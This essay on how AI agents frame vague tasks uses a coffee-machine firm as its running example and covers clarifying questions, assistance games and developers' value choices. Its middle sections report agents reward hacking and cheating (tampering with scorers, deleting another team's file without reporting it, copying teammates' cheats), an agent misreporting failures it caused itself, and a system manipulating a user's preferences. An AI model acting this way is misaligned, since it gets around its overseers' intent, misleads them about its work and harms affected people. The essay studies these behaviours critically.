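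## Who frames the problem when an AI agent gets an open-ended task?

A model specification covers how an AI agent should behave in general, but the brief for a particular job comes from the person using the agent and may be only one line long. Suppose the owner of a small firm that sells coffee machines online tells an agent to "reduce customer complaints". The agent can read the firm's email and records, edit its website and write to its suppliers. It could get the machines mended, change the refund policy or make complaining harder, and the owner hasn't said which she wants.

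In this invented example, 1,000 customers a month have a problem, and all of them complain. Of these, 600 have machines that leak, and 400 are waiting for refunds on machines they returned unopened. A better seal would stop the leaks but take three months to introduce. Same-day refunds would end the waiting at once. Removing the complaint form from the website would stop 700 people from complaining without helping any of them.

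| Remedy | Monthly complaints after six months | Customers with a problem next month | Customers with a problem in the sixth month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better seal | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Same-day refunds | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| No complaint form | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each remedy is the best on one of these measures, so an agent that picks the measure has largely picked the remedy.

### Where the agent decides

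The agent first has to interpret the request to "reduce customer complaints." The owner may want happier customers, less work for her support staff or a better rating on a review site. Next the agent needs a measure. An agent that counts the rows in the complaints log has already chosen one, even if nothing in its record of the job looks like a decision.

The agent also sets the scope of the job. If it considers only what it can change directly, it will leave out the seal, because changing it involves a supplier and the owner's money, and choose between the refunds and the form. Too wide a scope also causes trouble. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4 per cent of them as overeagerness, which roughly means doing more than the user wanted, and only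 6.0 per cent as reward hacking, or cheating on a task. Nobody has verified the reports, and users may be more likely to notice and report a surprising intrusion than a cheat.

Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop, because "reduce" doesn't specify an amount. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives some reason to expect agents to stop too early. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

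These tasks come from one organisation, and human designers also get stuck on early ideas. But relying on first attempts is a particular handicap when the problem is unclear, because designers often discover flaws in the brief by finding flaws in a solution. An agent that overrates its own work is also a poor judge of whether to try again.

In an earlier round of the same tests, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*, models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit for other models so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the conclusion would not have known that the agent's own choice of limit had caused the failures.

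### How models fill the gaps

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how models handle unstated requirements. They call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements and so allows several valid but inconsistent behaviours. For each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), they drew up 20 plausible requirements. They wrote prompts that each contained ten of these and checked three models' answers against all 20.

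In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time, but on average, leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6 per cent. Models reliably met unstated requirements about format in 70.7 per cent of cases, but conditional ones, such as warning a traveller about the weather, in only 22.9 per cent. An agent working for the coffee machine firm might therefore put a summary at the top of its report without being told, yet miss an unstated rule such as "ask me before changing anything that affects people who are owed money".

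Yang and colleagues kept a requirement if at least one of three people thought it important, so some of the omissions might not have bothered a particular user. The models are also old, and newer ones probably guess better. But a good guess about what most people want can still be wrong for this owner.

Defaults also change without warning. When a developer updated its model, performance on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 per cent, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. The owner could give an agent the same instruction in March and in September, and the agent could interpret it differently.

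Writing everything down isn't a full remedy, even for someone who knows everything she wants, because accuracy on the stated requirements could fall by 19 per cent as more were added to the prompt. Yang and colleagues raised accuracy by 4.8 per cent on average by using programs to optimise which requirements to state or how to word them. Developers usually start with a short prompt, see what goes wrong and add instructions. This is a modest form of co-evolution, and it misses faults that don't appear in the few outputs they inspect.

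### What asking gains and costs

An agent could also ask the user questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real reports of software problems, each with tests that show whether a fix works. GPT-4o shortened every report, removing much of the detail. The study then compared agents that got the full report, agents that got only the short version, and agents that got the short version and had to question a simulated user. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, had the full report and answered only from it.

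All six models solved more problems when they asked questions, by as much as 74 per cent, though none did as well as with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its full-report performance, while Llama 3.1 reached 54 per cent. Sonnet 4 also took an average of 75 steps instead of 65. Some questions, about which files to change, were unnecessary because an agent can find this out from the code.

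The models generally went ahead without asking questions unless the researchers told them to ask. When asking was optional, most could not reliably tell a vague report from a complete one. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this well, with accuracies of 89 and 84 per cent.

Asking questions may help less in practice, because real vague reports keep error messages and code snippets more often than the shortened ones did, which leaves less to recover. The number of extra steps also doesn't measure the main burden on a real user, who can get tired of answering in a way a simulated user can't.

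Newer work tries to improve which questions agents ask. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that models that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, and that agents may ask about things the requirements already cover. Its method searches broadly for possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it struck a better balance than three other methods on coding agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

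These experiments test how well an agent retrieves requirements that somebody already has, a limitation that matters more for open-ended tasks. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* had a complete report before the agent asked anything. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), where an agent questions a client before building new software, the client also answers from a complete set of requirements. *ClarEval* (2026) is slightly more realistic because its users' replies may be partial or introduce new ambiguities, but the researchers script those replies in advance. Such tests match the situation in Simon's account of design, but they don't show how an agent would work with an owner who, as in Schön's account, forms some of her requirements when she sees the results.

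### Cheating and reframing

An agent that removes the complaint form has changed the problem from unhappy customers to incoming messages. Designer 3 also changed his problem when he took on the train's toilets as well as its litter, and the judges admired the result. The difference is whether the new problem still serves what the principal wanted from the old one. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". A legitimate reframing can fail the check while serving the intent. For example, the agent might propose writing to everyone who bought a coffee machine to warn them about the seal and offer a new one. Complaints would rise next month as people discovered leaks they hadn't noticed, but the owner might be glad to have prevented worse damage.

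A practical test is whether the owner would accept the change if she knew exactly what the agent had done and why. The agent can't assume she would, because the warning letters would cost her money, so it should take the proposal to her, as designer 3 wanted to do with the railway. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) measures whether agents serve the outcome people want, and its title describes how the agent should treat her one-line brief.

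The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the percentage of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs, and that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

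According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. At the coffee machine firm, deleting complaints from the log would be tampering, removing the form would undermine the goal, and paying refunds without authority would cross a boundary. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

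The low cheating rates among the top agents are good news, but they don't show that these agents would choose the right frame. Researchers can count cheats reliably when they have settled a task's intent beforehand. Efroni, for instance, plants detectable cheats in the tasks. An agent that honestly takes "reduce complaints" to mean "pay refunds faster" hasn't cheated, but it may have solved a problem the owner cares little about.

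The owner might also be glad that the complaint form is gone. The agent then hasn't cheated her, and it meets the aim of intent alignment, but her customers could fairly object. Value alignment would require the agent to take their objection into account.

When agents work in teams, the first one to interpret the task may frame it for the rest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat by a teammate, 94 per cent cheated. Some of this copying may be reasonable, since acceptance suggests that the person in charge doesn't mind cheating. But most agents copied a cheat even when it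 was labelled as rejected.

### Going back to the client

A human designer can call a client whose request is unclear, and an AI agent can usually message the client just as easily. The models in *Ambig-SWE* asked useful questions once someone told them to. A designer has the advantage of often knowing when to ask. She may have visited the warehouse, met the support staff and learned from earlier jobs what annoys this client. She also expects to be held responsible for the result. Even so, people sometimes fail to ask a question they should, as CarCorp's staff did when they changed the target of the loan project.

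Human professionals still produce acceptable work far more often than AI agents on many open-ended jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on an index of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and animation. Evaluators judge whether an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent for the best agent when the index began. Agents can fail by executing poorly as well as by misunderstanding the client, so the index doesn't measure framing alone.

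### Ask, show or act

The agent can ask before it starts, show the owner some alternatives, or act and report its assumptions. A simple calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the agent's default is wrong, q the chance that the owner's answer would put it right, c the cost of a wrong choice and a the cost of asking. Asking pays on average if

p × q × c > a

Suppose that p is 0.3, q is 0.9 and a question takes five minutes of the owner's time. If undoing the wrong remedy would take ten hours, asking saves 0.3 × 0.9 × 600 = 162 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the question is about the title of a report, which takes two minutes to change, asking saves about half a minute, so the agent should choose one without asking.

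Asking fails if the agent underestimates p and so sees no need to ask. It also fails if q is close to zero because the owner has never thought about the matter. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies both how missing information affects success and which questions users can answer. A question can also hide a choice. An owner who is asked "Should I shorten the complaint form or move it?" may forget about the seal.

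Showing alternatives works better for someone who can't describe what she wants but would recognise it. The agent could give the owner the table of remedies and let her choose. This fails if all the alternatives share a frame, as three designs for the same form would. An agent that relies on its first idea may well produce such a set. The owner also may not be able to tell from a plan on paper what would bother her in practice.

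Acting first and reporting assumptions suits work that takes little effort and is easy to undo, such as drafting a letter. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of vague requests to AI research agents, puts agents that do this in a separate category, between those that ask and those that show no sign of having noticed the gap in the request. The approach is a poor option when the action can't be reversed, such as deleting another team's file. It is also limited to the assumptions the agent has identified. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could not have reported that it was assuming its output limit was long enough while it was treating the failures as a discovery.

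The hardest case is an owner who learns what she wants only after seeing the result. Suppose she approves removing the form, the complaints stop arriving, and she then realises she had used them to decide which machines to stop selling. She had answered honestly when the agent asked, and the table of options she chose from was fair. The question "Do you use the complaints for anything?" might have reminded her, but no agent can think of every such question.

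The agent can limit the damage by trying a remedy on one type of machine for a month and then showing the owner some of the customers' messages as well as the count, so that she can change the brief before the agent goes further. Even a trial without a complaint form would leave some customers with a leaking machine and nowhere to report it, so it would be better to start with the refunds.

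## Does leaving the framing to users free developers from value choices?

If the owner of the coffee machine firm decides what "reduce customer complaints" means, the company that built her agent may seem to have no value choices left to make. It only has to build an agent that finds out what she wants and helps her get it, without knowing whether she should care more about leaks or late refunds.

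### Trying to do what somebody wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended the narrow aim of building AI systems that try to do what a person wants, and set aside the problem of "figuring out which thing is right". He called this aim "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP (2021).

An aligned assistant can still make mistakes. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for a woman who prefers oranges. It is aligned because it was trying to get her what she wanted, even though it got the fruit wrong. It would also try to ask which fruit she prefers only when she would want to be asked. Christiano thinks broader definitions of alignment include many problems that are much less urgent and probably need different techniques.

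The narrow aim of helping the user suits a problem that changes while people work on it. On Monday the owner might want fewer complaints, and by Friday, after reading some of them, she might want a better seal. An agent built to minimise complaints would then be working on the wrong problem, while one built to help her would change course when she did. Similarly, a firm of architects trains its staff to serve clients without knowing what any client will want built. The brief for each house can stay open under that same instruction.

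Christiano concedes that "what H wants", where H is the person, is even more problematic than "trying", and he counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. Researchers who study assistance games have tried to make the phrase precise.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a human and a robot:

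1. Chance picks a starting state of the world and a parameter θ, which encodes what the human wants. Both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the human sees the actual one.
2. At each step t, both players see the state s and choose their actions, aᴴ for the human and aᴿ for the robot.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and see what the other did.
4. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

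The robot's belief about θ assigns a probability to each possible value. After each human action, the robot multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with that value of θ would have acted this way, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally using only this belief and the current state.

In their example, the human and the robot make office supplies. The reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and that the robot starts out treating all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she considers only the reward from her own items, she makes two staples. The robot can then tell only that θ is below 0.5, so it estimates θ at 0.25 and makes 90 staples,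 which are worth 0.51 × 90 = 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that she likes both about equally, it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. Because they share the same reward, she has a reason to teach the robot what she prefers, and it has a reason to learn.

Early studies of such games mostly allowed about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, allowed more than 10⁴⁰⁰ by making each goal a house to build in a version of Minecraft. The player could see the plan of the house, but the assistant could not. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Players needed significantly fewer actions with its help than alone. They rated its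 helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

This is a good answer to the claim that engineers can't start until somebody has stated the goal. Even without a stated goal, the task of learning it and acting on it is well defined, and engineers can measure how well an assistant does it. But the answer is complete only if the human already has the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe θ as "static", and the Minecraft players saw the finished house as a transparent overlay on their screens. The players were like the clients in Simon's account of design, whose missing requirements are already in somebody's memory.

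The developer also decides which goals are possible. In the Minecraft game, every goal is an arrangement of ten block types, including air. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar game, using collected descriptions of tasks that people might want done. One model would play the human, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Whoever chose the tasks and the judge would decide what counts as help.

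### What deference leaves to the developer

Suppose the coffee machine agent also answers customers' questions. The owner has told it to describe the machines as reliable, and a customer asks whether they leak. The table lists six choices that somebody has to make before the agent can defer to anyone. A choice counts as one of ethical value if somebody affected could fairly complain about it.

| Choice | At the coffee machine firm | Ethical value choice? | Who else could make it? |
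|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a principal | Does the agent act only for the owner, or also for the customer it is talking to? | Yes | Legislators |
| Whose word prevails | The owner wants the leak kept quiet and the customer wants to know | Yes | Legislators and courts |
| What counts as intent | The owner's words, her wishes or her considered judgement | Often | The owner, once the agent can interpret her answer |
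| Defaults | Does the agent mention a fault that nobody asked about? | Sometimes | The owner, for defaults she knows about |
| Refusals | Will it write false reviews for her? | Yes | A public body, but not the owner |
| Effects on third parties | Do customers' lost hours count if she doesn't care about them? | Yes | A public body |

The developer can't escape the first choice by leaving it to the owner, because doing so already treats the owner as the person entitled to decide. LaCroix argues that alignment is always relative to a principal, so a system can be well aligned with one group and badly aligned with another. LaCroix calls the people who build, sell, regulate or use a system "shareholders" and the people it affects "stakeholders", and expects the most serious misalignment where these are different people. The owner is a shareholder, and a customer who has waited a month for a refund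 is a stakeholder. In an assistance game, the customer's wait matters only as much as the owner's θ weights it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention possibly extending the game so that the robot serves several people with competing objectives, but then somebody has to decide how to combine their rewards.

Intent can be understood in several ways. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible targets for alignment. An agent that followed the owner's instructions literally might delete the complaint form. One that followed her intentions would work out what she meant. One that followed her revealed preferences would buy the cheapest seal if she had always bought the cheapest part. Gabriel objects to relying on revealed preferences because many different goals can explain the same behaviour, people sometimes choose things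 that harm them, and people with few opportunities may learn to want very little.

The fourth target is what she would want if she were rational and informed. Choosing it requires the developer to decide how to correct her actual preferences, and a well-informed owner may still want to cheat her customers. The last two targets are her interests and values. Stealing might sometimes serve her interests. Values here means what the agent morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

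The owner could choose from this list herself, but the agent would need a rule for interpreting her choice. Suppose she hurriedly ticks a box marked "do what I would want on reflection". An agent that follows her words will start using her considered judgement, but one that already uses her considered judgement might first try to work out whether she would have ticked the box if she had thought about it. The developer has to supply the initial rule for interpreting her choice, although in most everyday tasks the different rules will lead to the same action.

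Defaults are partly a matter of fact. Suppose that 60 per cent of owners who care only about the number of complaints would write "get complaints down by Friday", and so would 30 per cent of owners who care about the customers. An agent that initially thinks the two kinds of owner are equally common will, after reading this message, put the chance that the owner cares only about the number at two thirds. If it starts by assuming that only 20 per cent of owners are of the first kind, it will put the chance at one third. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a recent study of these games, points out that the robot's conclusion depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Engineers can estimate all these percentages by studying owners, but they can't find out in the same way how large a risk of wronging a customer the agent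 should take.

Even the discount factor γ can hide a value choice. Same-day refunds would spare 400 customers a month from the start, while the new seal would spare 600 a month after a three-month delay. If the agent counts every spared customer equally and looks ahead indefinitely, the refunds are worth 400 / (1 − γ) and the seal 600γ³ / (1 − γ), so the seal is better only if the monthly γ is above about 0.87. The developer could have the agent learn γ from the owner, but would first have to notice that γ matters.

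### Wishes that the assistant helps to form

In the standard game, the robot learns θ but can't change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the AI system's action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next θ.

In one thought experiment, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would rate the first round at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later round at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, three rounds score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. Before his conversion, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but afterwards he wants it always to do so.

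Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems good, such as the system persuading Bob to take up running, which he hates at first and then loves. The mathematics therefore can't show which Bob's wishes should count. They compare eight rules for deciding, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One rule judges everything by a person's initial wishes, which can hold him to them after he has good reason to change. Another uses his final wishes, which rewards the system for changing them. A third allows only policies that every version of him would find at least as good as inaction, and often only inaction qualifies. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

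The owner's case is milder than Bob's, but she too forms some of her wishes in response to what the agent shows her. If it offers her only shorter complaint forms and she picks one, it may correctly infer that she now likes short forms. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude that the target of alignment can change and depends partly on the system. Their model separates the AI system's action from the "interaction structure", which is how the system presents information, frames options and asks for people's views. Designers and institutions set this structure, so a developer can influence what users want even if the agent always defers to those users.

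A defender of assistance games could define θ more abstractly, as how the owner would respond to anything she might see, so that θ stays the same as she sees more. This works if she would end up with the same wishes whatever she saw first. But suppose she would choose the seal if she read the customers' messages before the accounts, and the refunds if she read the accounts first. θ would contain both facts, and the developer would still need a rule for which order should count.

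Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people and propose limits on that influence. These include limits on the conflict a system may create between someone's immediate wants and her longer-term commitments, and on how much she may later regret the outcome. Somebody has to set these limits. The system's influence may also change how she judges the outcome, so Kanwal and Tran want protection against manipulation as well. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from serving a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. Developers can test openness to revision fairly easily. A month after the owner adopts the short form, they can check whether she still knows the alternatives and can switch to one.

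### Fewer and thinner choices

Someone who favours deference can accept all this and reply that developers still face far fewer choices than a complete morality would require. The developer has to decide whether the agent may lie to the owner's customers, but not whether the owner should expand her firm, retire early or give her profits away. People who disagree about much else will mostly agree that the agent may not lie. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist aim, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from the maximalist aim of finding the best scheme. Deference with a few firm limits, as in OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec, is much closer to the minimalist aim. Gabriel accepts the case for avoiding bad outcomes, but warns that a safe and reliable system may still be far from what people truly want.

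The developer also doesn't have to make all these choices itself. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept, and considers three:

- **Existing agreement:** developers could start from principles that already have support across cultures, such as human rights.
- **A veil of ignorance:** people could ask what they would choose if they didn't know their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Someone who might turn out to be either the owner or the customer would probably want the agent to admit that the machine leaks.
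- **Social choice:** a voting rule or a similar procedure could combine people's different views.

All three have limits. Rights against harm have wide support but give no guidance on many decisions, and no voting rule satisfies every condition that people consider reasonable. Agreement can also be superficial. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Companies and other private bodies wrote the largest share of the documents.

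Law is often more specific. Many countries have rules about what sellers may tell customers and when they must give refunds, and a developer can build an agent that follows these rules without having chosen them. But the law might not stop a firm from removing its complaint form. If the agent removes the form on the owner's orders, the developer has made a value choice by allowing it. This kind of choice is familiar, since companies that sell email software also let firms ignore their customers.

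LaCroix doubts that a fair procedure would be enough. Even if everyone accepts the procedure, the goal that engineers write down may poorly reflect what people agreed, and outsiders may be unable to check. People with more power and expertise will also influence the procedure more. These are good reasons to let outsiders inspect agents after release. LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure the degree of misalignment for sufficiently complex goals, because anyone with a reliable measure could use it to write a better goal. That is too strong, because some measures are too slow for training but good enough for checking. For example, a developer can't interview every owner about every action, but it can interview fifty of them at length about what their agents did.

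### Time, roles and logic

Engineers who leave the framing to users can build and test methods for learning what people want before any particular user knows what she wants, as the Minecraft study shows. But they can't postpone every choice, because on the day of its release the agent needs some rule about whose instructions to follow and what to refuse. Gabriel also questions what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values people like later. Methods that maximise a total reward fit utilitarianism more easily than they fit rights, which forbid some acts however much good they would do. An engineer who chooses such a method early may therefore make some moral views harder to adopt later.

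Deference also lets developers leave some value choices to others. The owner can frame her own problem, and legislators can settle many of her conflicts with her customers. But the developer still designs the menus, questions and defaults through which she forms and expresses her wishes. Outsiders could limit these design choices too, though they would need to see how the product works and keep up as it changes.

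A developer can say "if the owner's judgement is the standard, this agent is better than that one" without endorsing the standard, but keeping the two separate takes work. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung discusses the view that technical alignment research makes only conditional claims like this, and finds that researchers seldom write that way. In the experimental studies Dung surveys, no abstract identifies an assumption as ethical or presents its conclusions as depending on one. In one influential study, the researchers let paid raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, then reported their main results without making them conditional on the raters' judgements.

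Dung's sample is small, and Dung says only a full review could show how common the practice is. Dung also accepts that researchers can't list every assumption, and that choosing which to mention itself takes judgement. But they can state the important ones. The developer of the coffee machine agent, for instance, could publish one score based on owners' judgements and another based on their customers'. If a new version raised the owners' score but lowered the customers', readers would see that calling it an improvement meant siding with the owners.
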